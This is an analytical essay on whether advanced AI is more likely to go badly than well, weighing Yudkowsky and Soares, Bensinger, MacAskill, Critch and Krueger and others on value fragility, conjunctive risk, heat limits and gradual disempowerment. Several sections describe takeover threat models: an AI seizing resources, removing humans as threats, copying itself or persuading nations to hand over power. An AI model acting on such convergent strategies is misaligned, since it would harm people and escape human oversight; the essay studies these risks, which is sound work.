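# Is it easier for AI to go wrong than right? The argument from the number of failures and the fragility of what people need

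## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Many people who think about advanced artificial intelligence find it easier to picture it going badly for humanity than going well, and some take this as a sign of danger. They argue that there are more ways to fail than to succeed, because people need breathable air, food, working institutions and much else all at once, and a powerful AI with the wrong goals could take away any one of them. Critics answer that counting possible futures doesn't show how likely they are, that a catastrophe also requires many things to happen, and that intelligence tends to create order.

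Estimates of the danger differ widely. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, So8res (2022), the pen name of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction, a figure quoted by Critch and Krueger (2020) in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. That survey is ten years old and is no guide to what researchers think now, but small disagreements about the facts can't easily explain a gap this large. Part of it comes from how people reason about futures they cannot observe.

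### Four claims that people run together

The simplest claim in the debate is that failure is easier to imagine than success. This claim is about human minds, so it could be true even if AI were perfectly safe.

Another is that there are more ways to fail than to succeed, which is a claim about the possible outcomes themselves. *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this in terms of steering, which means pushing events towards the outcomes that some goal ranks high. It argues that AI systems much smarter than people could steer the future in many directions, and "most directions aren't good".

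A third claim is that success needs many preconditions to hold at once, so the loss of any one of them is enough for failure. Critch and Krueger apply this to survival in what they call the Human Fragility Argument. This claim does not depend on what people can imagine either, because a precondition that nobody has noticed can make failure both likely and very hard to picture.

An opposing claim is that intelligence creates order. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts both this and the claim that failures are more numerous. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, he writes that the states of a system that people find useful are "a tiny sliver of the possibilities", so wind, waves and small children will flatten a sandcastle but never build one. Yet living things and minds use energy and information to make pockets of order. The two claims are compatible because random disturbance tends to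 ruin a useful arrangement, while directed effort can produce one. However, Pinker is describing order that benefits whoever makes it, which leaves open whether the order an AI system made would suit human beings.

### From Aristotle to the Anna Karenina principle

The idea that there are more ways to fail than to succeed is old. Aristotle used it in the *Nicomachean Ethics* to explain virtue, which he placed at a mean between too much and too little. A person can miss the mean in many ways but hit it in only one, just as a target is easy to miss and hard to hit. He traced the idea to the Pythagoreans, who placed evil with the unlimited and good with the limited. Aristotle still thought that some people are virtuous, because a person with practical wisdom can find the mean and choose it.

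The idea's modern name, the Anna Karenina principle, comes from the opening of Tolstoy's novel *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. According to the principle, an undertaking fails if any one key factor is missing. Jared Diamond popularized it in *Guns, Germs and Steel* (1997), using it to explain why people have domesticated so few wild animals. To be domesticated, an animal must be easy to feed, grow fast, breed in captivity, have a tolerable temper, not panic, and live in the right kind of social group. Zebras are hardy and would have been useful, but nobody could tame them. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold similarly concluded from the study of stability that good situations are more fragile than bad ones because they have to meet several requirements at once.

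Diamond's example also contains the start of a reply. Most species fail his test, but people have kept horses for thousands of years. Herders could try many species and keep the few that passed, so they did not have to depend on one picked at random.

### What a combination lock shows

A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible codes. One of them opens it and 9,999 do not. The owner opens it every day.

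Four quantities that the debate tends to merge differ in this case. The first is how easily somebody can imagine an outcome, which is much the same for success and failure, since an open lock and a shut one are equally simple to picture. The second is the number of scenarios, or described courses of events, that lead to an outcome. This depends on how finely someone divides up the events, so "she dialled a wrong code" is one scenario, or 9,999 if someone writes out the codes. The third is the share of the possibilities that an outcome fills, which is 99.99% for failure. The fourth is the probability of the outcome. A stranger who dials one code at random has one chance in 10,000 of getting in, while an owner who slips once in a hundred attempts has a 99% chance. The lock and the codes are the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from how each of them picks the code.

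Counting scenarios is the least reliable guide, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most worried people in the field, reject it. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they imagine a forecast that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. A writer could fill one book with stories that end that way and another with stories that don't, but that wouldn't make the forecast 50% likely. The forecast is bad because the outcome is very specific and nothing powerful is steering towards it. They believe the same is true of a future that suits human beings.

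Their case therefore depends on two claims, that good futures fill a small share of the possibilities and that developers have little ability to choose what their systems will steer towards. Critch and Krueger similarly expect that an arbitrarily generated AI system powerful enough to transform the Earth would make it unlivable, much as an arbitrarily generated planet would be unlivable. But they add that the real risk depends on the distribution from which the system comes, which depends in turn on how much effort people put into safety. They don't say how much effort would be enough.

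The lock is an easier case than AI in two ways. An owner who enters a wrong code loses a few seconds and can try again, but nobody can try again after extinction. The codes also form a finite list, so everyone agrees on what 99.99% of them means. Nobody has such a list of possible futures, and Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in which equally natural ways of measuring the same possibilities give different probabilities, suggests that listing them more carefully would not settle what a percentage of them means.

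### Conjunctive and disjunctive outcomes

An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things to all happen, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough to cause it. If success is conjunctive, failure must be disjunctive. For example, a machine that runs only when every part works will stop when any part breaks.

Suppose that a good future has 100 preconditions and that each of them is 99% sure to hold. Suppose also that they are independent, which means that learning whether some of them held would not change the probability of the others. Then the probability that all of them hold is

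0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

and at least one fails with a probability of about 63%, although no particular failure has more than a 1% chance. The answer is very sensitive to the starting figure. If each condition is 99.9% sure, all hundred hold about 90% of the time. If each is 95% sure, they all hold about 0.6% of the time. It would take unusual knowledge of a civilisation to say which of these figures fits it.

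People consistently misjudge these combined probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most subjects preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red (probability 0.48) to a bet with an even chance of winning. They also preferred the even chance to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (probability 0.52). Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people start from the probability of a single step and adjust too little. People therefore overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when every step has to work, and underestimate the risk that some part of a complex system will fail. This gives some support to those who think the public is too relaxed about AI, but the same error would also lead people to overestimate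 the risk of a catastrophe that requires a long chain of steps.

The figure of 37% assumes that the hundred conditions are independent. If they all held or all failed together, the probability that all of them hold would be 99%. If no two could fail together, the hundred 1% chances of failure would add up to 100%, and the probability that all of them hold would be zero. Knowing only that each condition is 99% likely therefore leaves the probability of complete success anywhere from 0 to 99%.

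So8res gives a long list of things that must go right: the state of the world must leave room for a safe way to deploy AI, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), and the organisation that gets there first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He grants that these conditions are correlated, especially through humanity's general competence, so survival is more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that institutions are competent. If they are, each of the hundred conditions has a 99.9% chance of holding; if they aren't, each has a 90.9% chance. Each condition still has a 99% chance on average, but the chance that all hundred hold is now about 81%.

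This does little to reassure Soares, because he thinks the common factor, competence, is low. He cites the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence. His figure of more than 90% therefore rests mainly on that judgement. He says that adding more problems to the list cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet, in which case the chance of meeting them all is lower than the product of their separate chances. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, gives an example. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted parties guards against some dangers, but it may make it more likely that a few people gather too much power. Distributing the models widely has the opposite effects.

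### Three meanings of "going right"

How small the target is depends on what counts as hitting it, and writers on the subject use at least three standards.

The least demanding standard is that people survive. Critch and Krueger use this standard when they call an AI system misaligned if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot live.

A stricter standard is that people survive and keep a say in what happens. Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop or reverse. People could survive some prepotent systems, so a world with one could have billions of living people and still fail this standard. However, Critch and Krueger allow that people might keep some ability to channel the system's effects, and it is debatable whether that amounts to a say.

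The most demanding standard is that the future comes close to the best possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses as its benchmark a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value and a "mostly-great" one at least 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even a peaceful, free and abundant world would reliably reach 50%, since it might, for instance, mistreat digital minds without anyone noticing. Meeting this standard does not guarantee meeting the other two. They do not count the end of the human population as extinction if a morally valuable successor replaces it, so a future without people could in principle score well.

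Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how quickly such a target shrinks. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The calculation is the same as in the example of the hundred preconditions, except that each factor can partly succeed, and it depends just as heavily on independence. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a critical reply, objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which are not hard to imagine. The objection seems right, since a product of positive numbers cannot be negative.

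So people who agree that the target is narrow may have different targets in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all the difficulty lies in surviving. If humanity avoids wiping itself out, they expect that the future will probably be wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most of what could be achieved may be lost even if everyone lives. Their view implies that many futures that now seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, would be worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious.

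## The case that good outcomes are a small target

The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has three premises. The first, according to *Are you just pessimistic?*, is that researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point. The second is that developers have little control over what such a system would steer toward, and the third is that most of the possibilities are bad for people.

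The premise about control comes from how developers make modern AI systems. They adjust a system automatically until its behaviour scores well in training, instead of writing its goal line by line, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI rather than craft it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a system would behave later. Acting kindly 95% of the time doesn't show that a system is 95% kind, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour while the system has few options. Those motives could lead to very different outcomes once it was able to reshape the world.

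The premise that most directions are bad doesn't require AI to hate anyone. Another page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, considers a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that wants to learn truths. Some people hope it would keep humanity around as a source of truths, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that on any exact measure of truth-seeking, there would be more efficient ways to get a high score than looking after happy, free humans. They think this holds for almost any goal, so people would do well only if the AI cared about them in particular, and otherwise it would use the Earth's resources for something else.

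They think this outcome is overwhelmingly likely but not certain. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the book's title to what someone might shout at a friend who is about to drink poison. They also believe humanity could halt AI development and, given a lot more time, learn to build superintelligence safely. A long delay would not make the target any larger, so this hope depends entirely on people learning how to hit it.

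### Why they refuse to weigh stories

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to settle on a middling probability of disaster just because one has heard both hopeful and frightening stories about AI. They illustrate this with a forecast of exactly eight purple whales. Anyone refuting the whale stories one at a time would keep answering that the story is too specific and events could go in many other ways. They say they are in the same position whenever somebody suggests a new way a superintelligence might turn out to be kind. Uncertainty doesn't help the hopeful side either. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay by Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody has a 50% chance of winning the lottery just because they will either win or not.

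A forecast of eight purple whales would be quite reasonable if a government that controlled the oceans wanted them. So the comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only if a future that suits people is also a small target and whatever comes to dominate the world doesn't aim at it. Billions of people now aim at human welfare, with some success. The worry is that they would stop being the dominant force.

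The example also can't show that good futures are a small target, because it relies on everyone already knowing enough about whales to see that eight purple ones would be a strange coincidence. The claim about good futures needs its own defence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a reader who still put the odds at fifty-fifty would have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

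### Bits of steering

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how small a target is in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by how much some agent prefers them, and let p be the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent reached. Then

bits of steering = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p

If half of all outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, the agent has done 1 bit of steering. Each further bit halves that share, so hitting a target of one in 1,048,576 (2^20) outcomes takes 20 bits.

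Twenty coins on a table can lie in 1,048,576 different ways, and only one of them is all heads. Throwing all twenty at random until they all showed heads would take about a million throws on average, but turning over each coin that showed tails would take seconds. A small target is therefore easy to reach for an agent that can see what is wrong, wants to fix it and has the means to do so.

There are many real cases of small targets being hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but natural selection has produced them more than once. Selection has no foresight, so the aiming need not be conscious, but something has to favour better attempts over worse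 ones.

More intelligence means more bits of optimization, but those bits are measured against the agent's own preferences. A superintelligence could steer the world into a state that it ranks very highly but that ranks near the bottom for people.

The number also depends on a default distribution that the formula does not show. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, this distribution can represent what one would expect to happen if the agent did nothing. If the coins were weighted so that each landed heads 99% of the time, twenty heads would take about 0.3 bits instead of 20. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. No exact figure exists for the future of humanity, and critics of counting arguments deny that a suitable default distribution exists.

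Rank can also be a poor guide to value. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem in which half of all the solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. One bit of steering is enough to reach that half, and a hundred more bits would add at most 0.01. To show that good futures are a small target, it is therefore necessary to show that value falls quickly below the top of the ranking.

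### Losing one component of value

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values reliably and in detail. In one of his examples, a mind that has nearly all of those values but lacks boredom finds the single best experience and repeats it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they reflect anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped its friends without having done either. A third makes real discoveries but gives no weight to conscious experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would.

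Yudkowsky's insistence on human values leaves room for creatures quite unlike us. He accepts that they could have lives worth living, and would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't follow. But he thinks the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, and that a mind without it would have no reason to create one.

He also denies that intelligence would supply the missing values. A mind with almost any goal has a reason to explore, because it might find a better option. But once further searching is no longer worthwhile, it should repeat the best option it has found. On this view, people want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way, and a superintelligence would not necessarily share that desire.

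Yudkowsky and Soares now treat the mind without boredom as a thought experiment. They say that engineers who could give a system every human value except one could almost surely also keep it from acting until they had finished.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes more seriously the hope that AI might care about people just a little. Suppose a system picked up millions or billions of preferences from its training data, and one of them was for free people to get what they want. Even a billionth of the universe would be a great deal for humanity. The supplement calls this hope an illusion for two reasons. First, preferences interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out agonising parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to edit them first. Second, "free people getting what they want" has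 many possible readings. A system might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. These examples are illustrations, not predictions.

In these cases the system has the wrong definition, which is different from having the right one and giving it little weight. *On the fragility of values* separates the two errors. Let U be a complete and correct measure of human value, and let W be some other goal that can add between 0 and 1 unit. A system that maximises U + W will never give up more than one unit of U, because W could not make up for a larger loss. If one unit is a small loss, the result is still good, so human values can survive competition from a limited goal like W when U is complete. But if U leaves out a component of human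 value, the system has no reason to protect that component.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a system could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean, so its designers wouldn't have to write out U by listing and weighing every human desire. The designers would still have to get it to care about the right notion of "people" and of what those people are trying to do. More importantly, the system would have to let people correct it when they found a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present methods can achieve any of this, especially when companies are racing each other. But their concession means that the number of human values isn't the main obstacle.

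It is less clear why a small error should do so much harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, says the closest thing to a formal argument that he has seen is extremal Goodhart. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Suppose that a slightly wrong measure of value agrees fairly well with the right one across ordinary situations. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, including situations unlike any of these. If the correlation breaks down there, a maximum score on the wrong measure is no evidence about the right one, and the expected result is no better than a point picked at random. Similarly, school marks reflect knowledge reasonably well when pupils study, but a pupil who cared only about marks might do best by stealing the answers.

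Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He also mentions Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are a special kind of small difference, since each removes a whole component of value. They don't show that a mind with slightly too little love of novelty would produce a worthless future.

### A plan chosen at random

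Bensinger gives another argument for the danger, which doesn't depend on what a system wants. He imagines all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by their length, and keeps only those that would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger believes that if someone picked one of these successful plans at random and carried it out, it would very probably kill everyone.

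Bensinger argues that a plan that succeeds at a difficult task will usually involve gaining a great deal of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to acquire resources and remove threats. Because these steps help with almost any aim, writers on AI call them convergent instrumental strategies. People's bodies, food, air and sunlight are all resources, and people are also a potential threat because they could build a rival AI with a different plan. He thinks this is hard to see because nearly all the impressive plans anyone sees today come from humans, who share many values and habits of thought.

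Most plans anyone could write down would do nothing, so the danger comes entirely from keeping only the plans that succeed. This makes the argument stronger than a simple count of good and bad possibilities. But Bensinger doesn't calculate what share of the successful plans are deadly, and that share could depend on how the plans are weighted. If shorter plans get more weight, each extra step to seize resources lowers a plan's weight, even though such steps also make success more likely.

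The argument depends on a second claim, that current machine learning will produce systems more like randomly chosen plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Bensinger believes this because developers are building powerful search processes rather than artificial people. A system trained to imitate human writing need not work like a human mind, just as a good model of clouds need not be a cloud. He thinks people are safe to live with because of complicated machinery in the human brain, which developers would have to copy in detail or replace with something safe.

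The argument depends mostly on this second claim, which is about what training does. If training on human language and human judgements selects strongly for plans that people would accept, a random successful plan is a poor guide to what an AI system would do. Since Bensinger wrote in April 2023, researchers have run relevant experiments on the aims of trained systems. He also said that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AI of this kind was 200 years away. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks that people could achieve a good outcome if they had time to learn how.

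### A stricter target than survival

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that good futures are a narrow target even if AI never escapes human control. They describe a peaceful and abundant "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. They doubt that this world would reach the 50% mark, and they find many ways in which it might fall short.

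One risk is that people might act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. The choice of theory hardly matters today, because health and education help whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied desires or things such as knowledge and friendship. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose. It might fill the universe with blissful beings that know nothing and love nobody, which would be close to ideal if a good life consists of pleasant experiences, but nearly worthless if it consists of things such as knowledge and friendship. It could also make the wrong decisions about how many people should exist, or let whoever arrives first claim the resources of other star systems.

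People in such a world might not notice that anything was wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the rise of agriculture most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and that these wrongs often weren't obvious even to the victims.

Their toy model multiplies factors together, which is why a single flaw can do so much damage. If nine factors are perfect and the tenth is zero, the average is 0.9 but the product is zero. With five random factors, the chance that the product reaches one half is about 1 in 1,330. By Yudkowsky's measure, reaching a future that good takes a little over ten bits of steering. If the five factors were added instead, a bad score on one would remove at most a fifth of the possible total, so the conclusion depends on value working like a product.

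Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer an argument that doesn't use this model. They call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most views that put an upper limit on value are fussy too. If a view limits good things and bad things separately, for instance, even a few bad things can remove most of a future's value. They conclude that only a small family of views is easygoing, and that these views have serious problems of their own.

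A reader who finds it absurd to call a flourishing galaxy an almost total loss can take that absurdity as a reason to doubt that value grows in proportion to resources. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against taking "a tiny fraction of the best" to mean "barren". The present world with all its pain removed might also reach only a tiny fraction of the best. A future can therefore miss this target by a huge margin and still be wonderful to live in, so the argument does not support the claim that AI will probably kill everyone.

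It also does not show that near-best futures are very unlikely. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the target on the assumption that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach it. Forethought's sequel examines whether people would make that effort, perhaps by coming to agree about what is good or by bargaining with those who disagree. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to about 10% because of the arguments in the sequel, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis.

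### People differ and still live together

People disagree about religion, family, pleasure and justice, and most of them still live together. Carlsmith argues that if human values were as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, small differences between neighbours should be disastrous. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content to repeat the best experience for ever, and some see nothing wrong with happiness that has no contact with reality. By the standards of *Value is Fragile*, they would destroy nearly everything of worth, so Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI that turns the universe into something pointless.

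Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people share far more values than they notice. In the supplement, they compare these values to an enormous reef below the surface. When someone asks a friend for help, the friend understands without being told that the help should not involve kidnapping anyone. People disagree against this shared background, which an AI might lack.

Another reply is that people get along partly because none of them has much power. Forethought's sequel notes that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ideals can work for them together. Their goals would diverge if each side could remake the world to suit itself. Similarly, two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. People also have strong reasons to conform. For example,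 the Mormon Church ended its support for polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

This second reply saves the fragility argument, but it also applies to people. If strong optimisation makes even similar values lead to very different outcomes, it should do the same with the values of two well-meaning people. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. They have a lot in common, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even a later version of themselves.

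Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips. If he is right, at least some differences in values do not ruin everything, even under extreme optimisation. But an AI's values might differ from ours much more than one person's differ from another's. We can't learn from human neighbours how much difference would be too much, because no neighbour has ever had the power to ignore everyone else.

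## The case that people and societies depend on many conditions at once

Arguments about lost value are hard to check because people disagree about what makes a future good. Survival is easier to study because physiologists can measure, for example, how much heat the human body can survive. Critch and Krueger base their argument that AI is dangerous on physical limits of this kind.

### The Human Fragility Argument

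The argument is about prepotent AI, which would transform the Earth in a way that people could not stop even if everyone alive agreed to try. Critch and Krueger do not assume superintelligence, because narrower abilities might be enough. An AI system might outdo all human scientists and engineers and expand its industry until people could not resist it, just as other animals cannot resist ours. It might copy itself and use up resources too fast for anyone to react, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent host. Or it might persuade nations to hand over their resources. They think such a system is probably possible, because they see no reason why evolution should have made humans unbeatable at controlling their surroundings.

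They then compare what people and machines need. People need temperature, air pressure and radiation to stay within narrow ranges, and they need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and air free of many poisons. Engineers can already build machines that work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. An AI system could therefore keep changing the Earth long after people could no longer live on it.

Many kinds of change would break one of these conditions if they continued for long enough. Each route to extinction may be unlikely, but there are many, so the chance that at least one occurs is much higher, just as a hundred separate 1% risks add up to a large one. This is why Critch and Krueger expect a prepotent system built without any safety effort to make the Earth unsurvivable. They say that without a rigorous theory of global safety, nobody can tell how much such effort would reduce the risk.

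People have already transformed the Earth on the scale that prepotence requires, and survived. Farming and industry cleared forests, dammed rivers and altered the air while the population grew from a few million to more than eight billion. But the people who made those changes had to breathe the same air and eat the same food as everyone else, so they had a reason to limit the damage. An AI system would have no such reason unless its makers gave it one. The argument is strongest when whatever is changing the Earth does not need what people need.

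Humanity's long survival is only weak evidence against the argument. Critch and Krueger point out that nature has not wiped people out in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened in n trials, gives

1/(n + 2) = 1/102 ≈ 1%

for the next century. But this estimate assumes that conditions stay much as they were, and prepotent AI would by definition change them.

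### What the body can stand

People can be in danger well before oxygen, water or plants run out. La Rinconada in Peru, the highest permanent town, is at about 5,100 metres. The air there supplies roughly half as much oxygen as at sea level, and hardly anyone lives higher. Seawater is about 3.5% salt, which is saltier than the urine that human kidneys can make, so drinking it dehydrates people. Rice often fails to form grain if the air is hotter than about 35 °C while it flowers.

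The limit for heat has proved hard to determine. Researchers usually express it as a wet-bulb temperature, the reading from a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing past it. Evaporation cools the cloth, as it cools sweating skin, but less effectively in humid air. In 2010, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that nobody could survive for long at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. They assumed that the skin stays at 35 °C or below, so even unlimited sweating could not carry the body's heat away at that wet-bulb temperature.

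Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, tested this figure on young, healthy adults. The volunteers did light everyday activity while the researchers looked for the point where their bodies could no longer keep a steady temperature. In humid air at 36 to 40 °C, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.55 °C, and no one reached 35 °C. The limit was even lower in hotter, drier air, where the volunteers took in heat faster than their sweat could remove it.

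Huber later helped to explain the gap. *Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024) notes that the volunteers' skin warmed to 36–38.5 °C, that people can sweat only so much, and that clothes slow evaporation. The volunteers also lived in temperate Pennsylvania, so people used to extreme heat might do better. Adults aged 65 and over did worse, even though they were relatively healthy.

However, *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* explains that the older figure was a prediction about survival, while the tests found the point where body temperature starts to climb during minimal activity. Estimates of the survival limit still disagree. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts it at a wet-bulb temperature of about 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones, depending on conditions.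 Of the four models compared in *HomoTherm*, one gave 35 °C and the others more than 37 °C.

This disagreement matters to the Human Fragility Argument. If someone in 2020 had told an AI system to keep every inhabited place just below a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, the best-known limit, healthy young people would still have overheated. Heat is also one of the easier conditions to study, because researchers can test its effects on volunteers and stop before anyone is hurt.

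### How societies add conditions of their own

Most people no longer find or grow their own food, so their survival also depends on a working economy. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that technology may make that economy easier to break. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "black ball" for a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim thinks a civilisation could collapse without inventing one, because useful technologies come to depend on each other. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

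He gives farming as an example. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and remote servers. If the servers fail, a maize grower may be unable to run the irrigation, and a dairy farmer who has given up paper records may not know what feed to order. The neighbours may be unable to help because they could be using the same servers.

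Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several suppliers or safeguards together. In 2011, carmakers that had tried to protect their supplies of components discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory in Japan, which a tsunami had shut down. Manheim also cites a study of consumer-goods, healthcare and manufacturing firms, which found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same companies further up the chain.

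Firms will spend less on preventing such failures than would be best for society, because a firm can lose no more than everything it has, however much harm it does to others. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety can increase the eventual damage. If breakdowns become rare but remain possible, engineers have time to build more on top of a hidden weakness. By the time it causes a failure, the older equipment may be gone, along with the people who knew how to use it.

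This dependence can lead to collapse only if there is no simpler system to fall back on and failures either spread or strike many systems together. Manheim says his hypothesis would be wrong if new technologies in every critical field favoured robustness, if resources became plentiful enough to make backups easy to provide, or if engineers learned to spot weaknesses in advance. Engineers can already design robust systems, such as computer networks that keep working when individual machines fail, but they can plan only for the faults they expect.

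The word "indefinitely" also makes the hypothesis weaker than it sounds. Even a constant 0.1% chance of collapse each year would add up to about 63% over a thousand years, so collapse could be nearly certain in the very long run and still be unlikely this century. Manheim thinks the risk from farms' growing dependence is probably not yet critical, and a shortage of metallic paint is much less serious than a famine.

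Automation could make matters worse. When a technical system fails, people can often improvise, and Manheim thinks this flexibility partly makes up for the fragility of machines. The more work people hand to automated systems, the less they can improvise.

### When institutions no longer need people

Automation could also take away a reason institutions have for looking after people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and firms serve people partly because they cannot run without human work. Votes and boycotts help, but much of the protection comes from this need. AI could remove the need gradually, without any system rebelling or seizing power.

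In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers as pay, and about 70% of national output is consumer spending. Farmers, shippers and baristas bring people coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces.

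States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs human police, who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helps explain why states came to offer public education and political rights. They cite rentier states as evidence of what happens when the dependence weakens. These states live on income such as oil revenue, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for its police and army would need its citizens even less.

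They expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human soldiers may fear a rival that has replaced them. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

At first, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread automation leaves people unable to afford to survive. Critch and Krueger had already imagined an extreme version in which autonomous companies mine, manufacture and trade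 with each other. Once those companies no longer needed human workers or customers, people would have nothing to bargain with, and the companies' pollution and use of resources could destroy the conditions the human body needs.

Culture might lose a similar safeguard. Ideologies have always needed living followers, so those that badly damaged their own communities tended to die out. AI systems could keep such an ideology going no matter how much it harmed people.

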